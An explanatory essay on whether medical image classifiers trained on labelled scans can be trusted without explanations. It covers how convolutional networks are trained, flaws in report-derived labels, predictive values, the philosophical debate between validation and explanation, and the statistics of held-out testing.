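# Can a medical image classifier trained only on labelled scans be trusted without an explanation of its decisions?

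## How a classifier learns to read scans from labelled examples

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a label ("cancer" or "no cancer") or a score for how likely the label is. Developers usually build one by supervised training. They collect many scans, label each with the answer they want the program to give, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers come close to those labels. Because nobody writes down what cancer looks like, the finished classifier may be accurate even though its developers cannot describe which features of the image it uses or why those features are related to the disease. A classifier that nobody can describe in this way is called a black box. Some doctors and researchers think careful testing is enough to justify relying on a black box. Others answer that nobody can tell when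 it will fail without knowing which features it uses.

### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. For years, the program that turns this grid into a score has usually been a convolutional neural network. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains for radiologists how these networks work. A small grid of adjustable numbers called a kernel, typically three by three, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. One kernel may produce large sums along horizontal edges, and another along vertical ones. The network sets negative sums to zero, shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, and passes the result to the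 next layer, whose kernels work on the feature maps instead of the pixels. Deeper layers therefore pick out more complex patterns. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the last features and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

A well-known early example is CheXNet, a 121-layer network that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained to detect pneumonia. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health, and shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels. According to Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the hospital's originals measured 3,000 by 2,000, so the network received less than a hundredth of the original pixels. The only medical information with each image was a label of 1 for pneumonia or 0 for its absence.

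Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The usual one for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is the label, 1 or 0, and p is the score. For a film labelled 1, the second term is zero and the loss is −log p. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a score of 0.5 about 0.7, and a score of 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Films with pneumonia were scarce in the collection, so a network could have kept its average loss low by scoring every film near zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on each positive film by the share of negative films in the training set, and the loss on each negative film by the share of positive ones, which gave the two groups equal total weight.

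The procedure then changes every adjustable number w in the network, whether in a kernel or in the final layer, by the rule

w := w − α ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. The rule moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. CheXNet's developers started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and updated it on 16 films at a time. They cut α by a factor of ten whenever the loss on a separate set of validation films stopped falling, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

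Neither formula refers to a feature of the lung. The update strengthens whatever pattern in the pixels brings the scores closer to the labels. That pattern may be a sign of disease or a shortcut, meaning a feature, such as a hospital's marker on the film, that is only correlated with the label in the data. In the computer-aided detection programs of the 1990s and 2000s, engineers chose the features themselves, such as the shape and margin of a mass in the breast. Knowing the features did not make those programs good. *Deep learning in breast imaging* recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved such software for mammography in 1998, and that larger studies later found it raised many false alarms without improving diagnosis. Networks that find their own features have outperformed this software where data are plentiful, but they provide no list of those features, only millions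 of numbers that mean little to a person reading them one by one.

### Where the labels come from

The network learns to predict the label, which can differ from the disease. The label may come from a biopsy, a lab test, a later examination, another type of scan or the patient's eventual outcome. It may also be one radiologist's opinion, the majority vote of several, or the output of a program that searches written reports for key words. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covers 186 studies of networks for cancer diagnosis. Half of the studies used a definitive standard such as tissue examination or follow-up, and only 3% of the 186 explained their choice of standard.

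The large public chest X-ray collections depend on labels taken from written reports because these are cheap to produce. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how well such labels match the images. For 500 chest X-ray studies, they compared labels from a panel of five radiologists who looked only at the images with labels from a radiologist who read only the summary of each report. Average agreement, on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted findings that the report reader had marked as uncertain. In 101 studies the panel saw an enlarged heart that the report labels left out. Doctors in intensive care take X-rays day after day and often do not mention a known finding again. In 65 studies the report labels recorded fluid around the lungs that the panel did not see, often because the report's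 author had earlier X-rays to hand and was describing fluid that had nearly gone. Some of the disagreement arose because the report reader was instructed to mark only the most specific finding, while the panel marked every one. The averages therefore overstate how far reports and images differ, but the differences over enlarged hearts and fluid are real.

A keyword search produced many wrong emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14, the collection used to train CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 films for each label. Emphysema is a disease that destroys lung tissue, but 86% of those with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, a largely unrelated condition in which air is trapped under the skin. Only 14% of the emphysema labels fitted the image, even under a generous rule that accepted any plausible sign.

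A biopsy or an operation avoids confusions of that kind, but doctors do not operate on everyone. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the 'truth'*, describe this problem for endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Surgeons have long confirmed it by looking inside the abdomen, but mostly in patients they already strongly suspect of having it. A classifier trained on those patients is likely to learn what the paper calls "investigation-worthy" disease, and it is uncertain how well it would perform on early or unusual cases, where help would be most valuable. Surgeons also miss lesions, and a classifier trained on their findings will learn to miss them too.

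A classifier learns different things from the same scans depending on how they are labelled. Radiologists normally grade knee arthritis by its visible signs on an X-ray. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a network on data from 2,877 people to predict how much pain patients reported (summarised in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*). They wanted to find out whether the usual grades missed causes of pain in disadvantaged groups. If they had trained the network on those grades, it would have learned to repeat any such errors, and the errors would have counted as correct answers in a test against the same grades. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that this sort of bias is harder to detect than other kinds.

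### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Both depend on a threshold, the score above which a scan counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

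In these definitions, "diseased" means "labelled as diseased". Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained a version of CheXNet to detect all 14 findings in ChestX-ray14 and tested it on films they had kept out of training, with labels from the same keyword search. The AUC was 0.77 for pneumonia and 0.94 for emphysema, the highest of the 14. Emphysema was also the least accurate label when Oakden-Rayner checked the labels against the images. Much of that 0.94 could have come from detecting air under the skin.

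A doctor with a positive result in hand needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of cases in the group that have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and give it 1,000 patients from each of two groups.

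| Prevalence | Diseased, flagged | Healthy, flagged | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 306 of 340 | 66 of 660 | 306 of 372, about 82% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 9 of 108, about 8% |

Both rows describe the same classifier. In a specialist clinic where 34% of patients have the disease, a positive result is strong evidence of disease, but in a screening programme where 1% have it, eleven of every twelve positive results are false alarms. Negative results are more reliable in the screening programme, where one of the 892 people cleared has the disease, compared with 34 of 628 in the clinic. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both groups, which may not be true if the disease is milder among people who come for screening.

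### Accounts and trust

None of these measures shows what the classifier responds to in the image. That requires an explanation, and people use the word "explanation" to mean at least three different things.

People who ask for an explanation sometimes mean the causal reason a feature signals disease. In pneumonia, for example, fluid and inflammatory cells fill the air spaces of the lung, which then absorb more X-rays and look whiter on the film. This is true of pneumonia whether or not a given classifier uses white patches to make its decisions.

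Others mean a post hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards for a single output of a classifier that was not built to explain itself. CheXNet's developers, for example, added a heatmap, which colours the regions of the film that most affected the score. The heatmap describes the classifier's behaviour rather than the disease, and it does not show which features of those regions mattered.

The word can also refer to a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read and check the steps it takes to reach a label. A simple example would be a program that measures the width of a lung nodule, grades the roughness of its edge and adds up points. A person can see every step, but may still lack a causal explanation if nobody knows why rough edges are associated with cancer.

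A full account of a classifier describes which features it uses and why they are relevant to the disease. Writing such an account requires knowledge of both the program and the illness, and someone who knows one well may know very little about the other.

A doctor can feel confident in a bad tool, so trust here means justified reliance for a stated use. There must be good enough reasons to act on the classifier's output in a particular way, for a particular kind of patient. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes a similar idea called "trust calibration", the skill of neither following a tool blindly nor ignoring it by reflex. This skill requires knowing what the tool is for, how well its makers tested it, which patients and images they developed it on, and what mistakes it tends to make. Sums like the one above show why the stated use matters. A positive result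 that is right 8% of the time may be a good reason for a radiologist to take a second look at a scan, but it would be a terrible reason to operate.

### How radiologists use these systems in 2026

Knowable Magazine reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Mesko (2026) puts the total in September at over 1,600 in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Authorised devices are not necessarily in daily use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 doctors said they used AI at work, but mostly for documentation and summaries.

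In radiology, AI tools move urgent scans to the front of the queue, mark suspected abnormalities and measure tumours. The radiologist usually still decides, and has to judge each alert without knowing how the network arrived at it, which takes time. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true findings from the false.

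Newer systems draft the text of a report as well as assigning labels. The FDA has given a chest X-ray tool from Aidoc its "breakthrough" designation, which marks a device as promising but does not permit its sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). It gave the same designation to another tool, from Harrison.ai, in November. In Europe, a certificate granted in September allows Vara's breast-screening software to report normal mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026). If the software cleared a scan that showed cancer, no second reader would catch the mistake.

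## Deciding what would justify trust: a record of accuracy or an explanation

Before a clinic lets software report mammograms that no radiologist will check, someone has to decide what would justify relying on it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two usual answers. According to the Validation View, a clinician may rely on a black box if it has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. According to the Explanation View, she may rely on it only if a post hoc explanation lets her understand why it produced a given output.

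On the Validation View, testing is enough to justify trust, while on the Explanation View, an explanation is needed as well as testing. The two views conflict over classifiers that have passed their tests but that nobody can explain. One could also reject both views and hold that doctors may use such a classifier without an explanation but need more than its test results before they act on its output.

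Ethicists disagree about which view is right, and reviews of the literature show only that the question is open. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, collected 44 papers that took a position on whether medical decision software must be explainable, leaving out those that discussed explanation without taking a side. Seventeen argued that it must be and 27 that it need not be, although according to ten of the 27 the answer could depend on factors such as the risk, the degree of automation or the usual standard of care. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

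Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for requiring explanations treat a black box as if it made decisions alone, when a doctor usually weighs its output alongside other evidence. But they find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling, and that exception matters for tools such as Vara's breast-screening software.

### London's argument for testing

The demand for explanations is older than today's neural networks. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout compared a program that gives medical advice to a specialist advising a doctor. The doctor can ask whether the specialist considered a certain finding and how much it mattered, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout thought a program should justify its advice in the same way, which would require a model of cause and effect in its field and principles for acting on it.

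In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London replied that medicine already relies on much that it cannot explain, so it makes little sense to demand explanations from software alone. Freyer and colleagues call this the double standard argument.

London grants that the demand for an explanation is reasonable in some fields. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know almost all the relevant causes and can calculate their effects. Doctors, however, use some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

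Doctors' theories are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed that it was false. A similar mistake led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among the people taking the supplements.

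London's next premise is that doctors often cannot say exactly how they make their own judgements. Patients in a clinic often differ from the patients in trials, so a doctor has to judge how age, other illnesses and many other factors will change the effect of a treatment. An equally qualified colleague might judge differently.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a theory. A rule that favoured explainable but less accurate systems would harm patients, because some would have their disease missed and others would undergo needless tests. But London does not think a good test score is enough, and argues that regulators should limit each system to the task for which it has been tested, as they limit a drug to certain conditions. Developers should test it on several sets of data and look for circumstances in which it becomes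 inaccurate. Before routine use, researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

The examples from history are sound, but they concern explanation meaning a causal theory of a disease, whereas the question of which features a classifier uses is about a program. Investigators can find out that a classifier responds to a hospital's marker on the film without a theory of pneumonia, and the failure of a theory about breast cancer is no reason to doubt such a finding. The mastectomy case shows that an explanation cannot replace testing, but not that testing is enough. London's partial reply is that people who can read a model's associations tend to mistake them for causes, and may then use the model for purposes that nobody has tested.

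London's claim about lost accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Blackman and Veerapen defend a version of it by treating the choice of a model as an optimisation problem. Let M be all the models that could do a task, E the explainable ones among them, and a(m) the accuracy of model m. Since E is part of M,

max a(m) over E ≤ max a(m) over M

so a rule that permits only explainable models can never raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. This is true, but the difference may be zero, and the inequality compares the best possible models rather than the ones developers actually build. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate.

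### The comparison with human judgement

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the same point about doctors as London. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a two. When people name some features, he can show them other twos that have none of those features. On this view, radiologists also recognise things without knowing exactly how.

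The comparison describes perception fairly, but almost anyone can check whether a figure is a 2, whereas doctors may need a biopsy or years of follow-up to check whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. A radiologist can also answer questions, which a classifier that returns only a score cannot do. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* concedes that the human brain is a black box too, but argues that a conversation can probe a person's decision in a way that is impossible with an opaque program. A colleague could ask the radiologist whether she had seen last month's film, or whether an old scar could have caused the shadow. Her account of her reasoning may be partly invented, but her answers could still reveal that she had overlooked something.

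David Naylor, a physician and former president of the university, appears in the same article and is less strict about testing than London. He thinks developers must validate diagnostic tools carefully and assess their effects, but he objects to the belief that everything needs a randomised trial. People who accept the Validation View may therefore disagree about whether a particular classifier has met its standard.

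### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

A more technical defence comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They call their position computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's results when the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In symbols, the claim is roughly

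P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

Two classifiers may get the same score on a small test, one because it is good and the other by chance. Only the first gives a reason to expect good results later. To tell them apart, developers can use four indicators of reliability that Durán and Jongsma take from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program's output against known solutions and real-world data, and vary the model to see whether a result depends on a quirk of how they built it. They can also look at how similar methods have succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that these indicators need some adjustment for medical AI.

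They also argue that explanatory software cannot remove the need for reliability. Suppose program A classifies skin lesions, and program P explains A's decisions by the size, shape and colour of each mole. A doctor who relies on P needs a reason to think it describes A correctly. P could leave out important variables or group cases in a misleading way, so the doctor now has to consider whether both programs are reliable.

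This is a good objection to trusting a heatmap because it is easy to look at, but it does not rule out explanations altogether. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, P need not be transparent if it has a good record. Researchers could test P by building a classifier that relies on a known feature and checking whether P identifies it. Durán and Jongsma also leave room for transparency as a further indicator of reliability. At one point they call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

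Durán and Jongsma regard an algorithm's reliability as necessary but not sufficient for acting on its result. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the algorithm and be putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to deliberate about the result.

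### Warnings against requiring post hoc explanations

Two papers from 2021 argue that regulators should not make explanations a condition of use. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues note that many such explanations come from a second, simpler program. Developers train it to imitate the black box's outputs, then present its workings as the reasons for the black box's decisions. The imitation cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would be no different from the original, so the reasons drawn from it may have had nothing to do with the decision. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly think they understand the black box better than before.

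They add that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, for no reason even an expert can see. An unfaithful explanation may also mislead people investigating a mistake. Users tend to turn a simple explanation into a story that fits what they already believe, which can make them overconfident.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. In the absence of suitable explanation methods, they recommend rigorous validation on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner is the radiologist who found the faulty emphysema labels described earlier.

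Neither paper shows that explanations are useless. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use them to form hypotheses or improve a system. They also make an exception for decisions about who gets scarce treatment. If a program's prediction of kidney damage determined who received dialysis, they would prefer a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because they think patients deserve a fair procedure with clear rules. Reading a scan doesn't usually determine who gets scarce treatment, but software that moves some scans to the front of a queue does ration radiologists' time.

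Babic and colleagues' objections to relying on explanations also do not make black boxes safe. They note that the FDA had cleared most AI devices, usually without a clinical trial, as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. They want more trials, at least for riskier devices. Many products on sale in 2021 had therefore not undergone the kind of testing that Babic and colleagues proposed as the alternative to explanation.

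The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo compares these positions in *The AI/ML Wars*, a post on her blog Error Statistics. She describes a Duke University model for choosing chemotherapy for breast cancer patients, which doctors used before anyone had properly validated it. Mayo does not think the model was a black box, so in her view opacity did not cause its failure. She also quotes the researcher David Watson, who objects that explanation methods do not estimate their own error rates. An explanation without an error rate does not meet the standard that the Validation View sets for the classifier.

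### The model that rated asthma as low risk

The best-known argument for looking inside a model comes from a program that used patient records instead of scans. Rich Caruana and colleagues wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other people. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. The network was trained on these outcomes and learned to associate asthma with survival.

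Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die. A network trained on these outcomes would correctly predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients and a 10% risk for the others. If a hospital used these predictions to choose whom to send home, it would send home the asthmatic patients, who most need treatment.

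Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read, so they could adjust the weight it gave to asthma. London thinks they drew the wrong lesson. The score correctly predicted who dies under current practice, which was what the data could support. It could even have helped doctors find patients for whom current practice was not enough. The mistake would be to treat it as a prediction of who would die without special care. London's remedy is to work out what the data can support, test the model for that exact use and permit no other.

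London is right about what the score meant, but an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the danger. Asthmatic patients in the test set would also have gone to intensive care and survived, so the low scores would have counted as correct. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have revealed the problem, but only after harming some patients. It was much easier and safer to notice that the model associated asthma with low risk and ask why. Someone who knew how the hospital treated asthma could also have predicted the problem from how the data were produced, without looking inside the model.

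That kind of mistake is harder to notice in a scan. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that an entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning on its own, whereas a pixel does not. A doctor can judge whether an explanation that refers to glucose makes sense. But when an explanation highlights a kidney, the doctor still does not know whether the classifier recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

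### Responsibility and the right to object

Holm defends the Explanation View on the basis of what doctors owe patients. In shared decision-making, the doctor and patient go through the evidence together and choose an option that suits the patient's values. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot tell her why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks this is too little information for such a decision, but allows that a record of accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

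The example concerns a choice of treatment, and much of the missing information is about the treatments rather than the program. Durán and Jongsma reply that patients lose control when software gives them a single option, whether or not anyone can explain the software. A doctor can still describe the alternatives and their risks. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already make some diagnoses by ruling everything else out, and call others "idiopathic", meaning the cause is unknown. Patients consent to treatment based on both kinds of diagnosis. When a classifier only labels a scan, the doctor can usually add independent evidence, such as a biopsy, before the patient has to decide about treatment.

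Responsibility is a harder problem. If a doctor follows a classifier and it is wrong, the patient will want to know why. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* notes that British clinicians have legal and professional duties to be open after a patient comes to harm. A doctor who relied on a black box cannot explain why it missed this patient's cancer, even if its overall miss rate was known to be, say, one in ten. Rejecting its advice can also be awkward, because the doctor has no reasoning to argue against.

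Defenders of black boxes often answer that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work. The comparison is limited, because engineers and physicists can explain an MRI scanner, while there may be no expert who can explain a large neural network. Cinà and colleagues also observe that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because complex equipment can fail and its users must know how to control those failures. Still, a doctor may not need a full explanation of the classifier to be responsible for a decision. Philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, whose work Freyer and colleagues summarise, suggest that a second doctor's opinion could settle a disagreement between a doctor and a program.

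A patient may also want to challenge a result. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that this requires information about the data used, the possible biases, the system's performance and its part in the decision. None of this information describes the image features behind the result. If software cleared a woman's mammogram, she could use it to object that the developers had tested the software on few women with breasts as dense as hers, but to object that the software had overlooked a particular shadow, she would need someone to find out what it had responded to.

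### Catching a mistake in one patient

Accuracy figures describe groups of patients, but a doctor assesses one patient at a time. In the specialist clinic described earlier, the classifier flagged 306 people correctly and 66 wrongly, and a doctor could not have told from its yes-or-no answer which flags were wrong. An explanation might make this possible, for example by showing that the classifier had responded to a wire on the patient's chest.

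Whether an explanation helps depends on how convincing it is when the classifier is wrong. Suppose doctors find the explanation convincing for 90% of correct flags. The table shows what happens if they also find it convincing for 90% of false alarms, or for only 60%.

| False alarms with a convincing explanation | Correct flags that convince | False alarms that convince | Convincing flags that are correct |
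|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 275 | 59 | 82% |
| 60% | 275 | 40 | 87% |

In the first row the explanation adds nothing, since 82% of all flags were correct, and it may do harm if it makes doctors more confident. In the second row the explanation is informative, but a doctor who dismissed every flag with an unconvincing explanation would avoid 26 false alarms and miss 31 people with the disease. The figures are invented, but they show what a study would have to measure to establish that explanations catch errors. Asking doctors whether they liked the explanations would be of little use.

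### Whether an approximate explanation can be good enough

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accepted by the *Hastings Center Report*, argue that post hoc explanations have value even though they only approximate what a black box does. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on those reasons. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how a classifier's answer would change if the input changed understands something useful about it, even without knowing its inner workings.

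Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved users' predictions of this kind, and another in which heatmaps helped radiologists to follow a classifier when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. They also cite studies with the opposite result, including one in which explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own better evidence. They conclude that post hoc explanations are useful under some conditions and that researchers need to find out which. The evidence they cite supports this claim, but the claim is much weaker than the Explanation View, because a tool can help under some conditions without being necessary.

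The comparison with human reasons is less persuasive. Hatherley and colleagues ask why critics hold software to a higher standard than people, whose explanations are often biased too. But medicine relies on training, second opinions and long experience of how doctors go wrong, as well as on doctors' explanations. They in effect recognise this when they recommend that hospitals combine post hoc explanations with information about a system's reliability, its training data and the company that made it.

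Holm defends approximation by citing the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law explains a great deal, although it describes no real gas exactly. Physicists know when it works well and when it fails, such as at very high pressure. Nobody knows this about most explanations of image classifiers. Holm accepts that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models. An explanation that met those standards would need its own record of accuracy, so even the Explanation View depends on testing.

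### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Supporters of the Validation View often say that a classifier should be treated like a drug. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which many randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective, although scientists have competing theories of how it works. Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust a drug because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it.

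The comparison with drugs shows that it is sometimes acceptable to rely on something we cannot explain. It is less helpful for deciding how widely a classifier's test results apply, because drug trials depend on some conditions that classifiers may not meet.

One condition is that the product is the same wherever it is used. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. A classifier's program may be the same everywhere too, but its answers depend on images made by local staff with local equipment. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who warns that a model's performance can drop severely even in another hospital in the same city. The critic's example is a program for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had outperformed specialists in development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the program could not grade. The staff could at least see that something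 was wrong, so a classifier that kept giving confident scores for poor images would be more dangerous.

Doctors also need some idea of which patients resemble those in the trial. Doctors may not know why lithium steadies mood, but they know the kidneys remove it, so they take extra care with patients whose kidneys work poorly. Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic who says a doctor can decide against lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can do the same with a black box, by comparing the patient with the people in its training data.

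That works for age, sex and other things that developers record, but it is less useful for images, because two patients of the same age and sex may have scans that differ in contrast, sharpness or the position of the body. Nobody can tell which of these differences matter without knowing which features the classifier uses. Blackman and Veerapen are right that explanations do not guarantee good performance elsewhere, and that developers should disclose how they built and tested a system. But if researchers found that a classifier relied on one hospital's film markers, they would have a strong reason to expect it to fail at another hospital, even before testing it there.

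Cinà and colleagues therefore call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drug candidates fail in them. Before running trials, developers could use explanations to discard classifiers that rely on medically implausible features, and then test the rest. Explanations would then be useful without being required for every decision at the bedside. The risk, as London's examples illustrate, is that a feature that seems implausible today may turn out to be a real sign of disease. Either way, a hospital that does not know which features a classifier uses can only find out how well it reads local scans by testing it on them.

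## Testing on scans the classifier has not seen

Hospital staff test a classifier by running it on labelled scans that it was not trained on and counting its mistakes. This is a held-out test if the scans come from the same sources as the training data. The same mathematics applies whether a neural network, a radiologist or a trained animal is being tested.

### What a test result guarantees

Let e be the true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes the classifier would make over all the cases it might meet, and let ê be its error rate on n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two can differ by ε or more:

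P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If the hospital accepts a probability δ of being misled, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the number of cases it needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 cases. If the classifier gets 10% of them wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the classifier's true error rate is between 8% and 12%. The formula has no term for the size of the network or the features it uses. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many cases, about 18,400.

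Sensitivity is estimated only from the diseased cases, so its margin of error has to be calculated separately. If 1% of people screened have cancer, 4,600 scans include about 46 cancers, and the same inequality puts the true sensitivity only within 20 percentage points of the estimate. Developers often add extra scans showing cancer to a test set for this reason. This improves the estimate of sensitivity, but it makes the share of positive results that are correct look much higher than it would be in screening.

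A classifier that catches every cancer in a test may also miss some later. If it misses a share p of cancers, it will catch all of n cancers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 0.05, so about one such classifier in twenty would pass the test without a miss. Among 10,000 women with cancer, that classifier would miss about 100 cancers. By the rule of three, after no misses in n cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

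All these figures assume that the test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about average performance on data like the training data. The contract no longer applies if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. It also covers only the average, so a classifier could pass while failing a small group of patients whose results nobody measured separately.

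Two photographs of the same person's eyes are not independent. They provide less information than photographs of two people, and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier may score higher by recognising the person. Developers must also choose a classifier before they test it. If they try 100 versions on the same test set and report the best, luck will raise the reported score. To guarantee the 2-point margin for all 100 versions at once, they would have to divide δ by 100, which raises the number of test cases needed to about 10,400.

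### Pigeons that learned to sort tissue slides

An experiment with pigeons shows how much a held-out test can reveal about a learner that cannot explain its decisions. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) put each bird in a chamber with a touchscreen showing a slide of human breast tissue. After pecking the slide, the bird chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign tissue and the other for cancer. A correct choice released a food pellet, and after a wrong choice the same slide came back until the bird got it right. Like a classifier, the birds learned only from images and the right answers. Their accuracy on 24 slides rose from 50%, chance level, to 85% in 15 days.

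The researchers then mixed in slides that the birds had never seen. They gave food for either answer on the new slides, so that the birds could not learn from the test. The pigeons classified 87% of the familiar slides correctly and 85% of the new ones. A different group learned to find microcalcifications, small specks of calcium on a mammogram that can indicate cancer, and scored 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones.

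The birds did much worse with breast masses, which radiologists also find hard to classify. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds were right about 80% of the time and the other two about 60%. On new masses, the group scored 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, against 74% for the familiar images. The birds had memorised the training images and could not recognise cancer in new ones. Nobody could have seen this from the two best birds' training scores alone, but testing each bird on just 20 new images revealed it.

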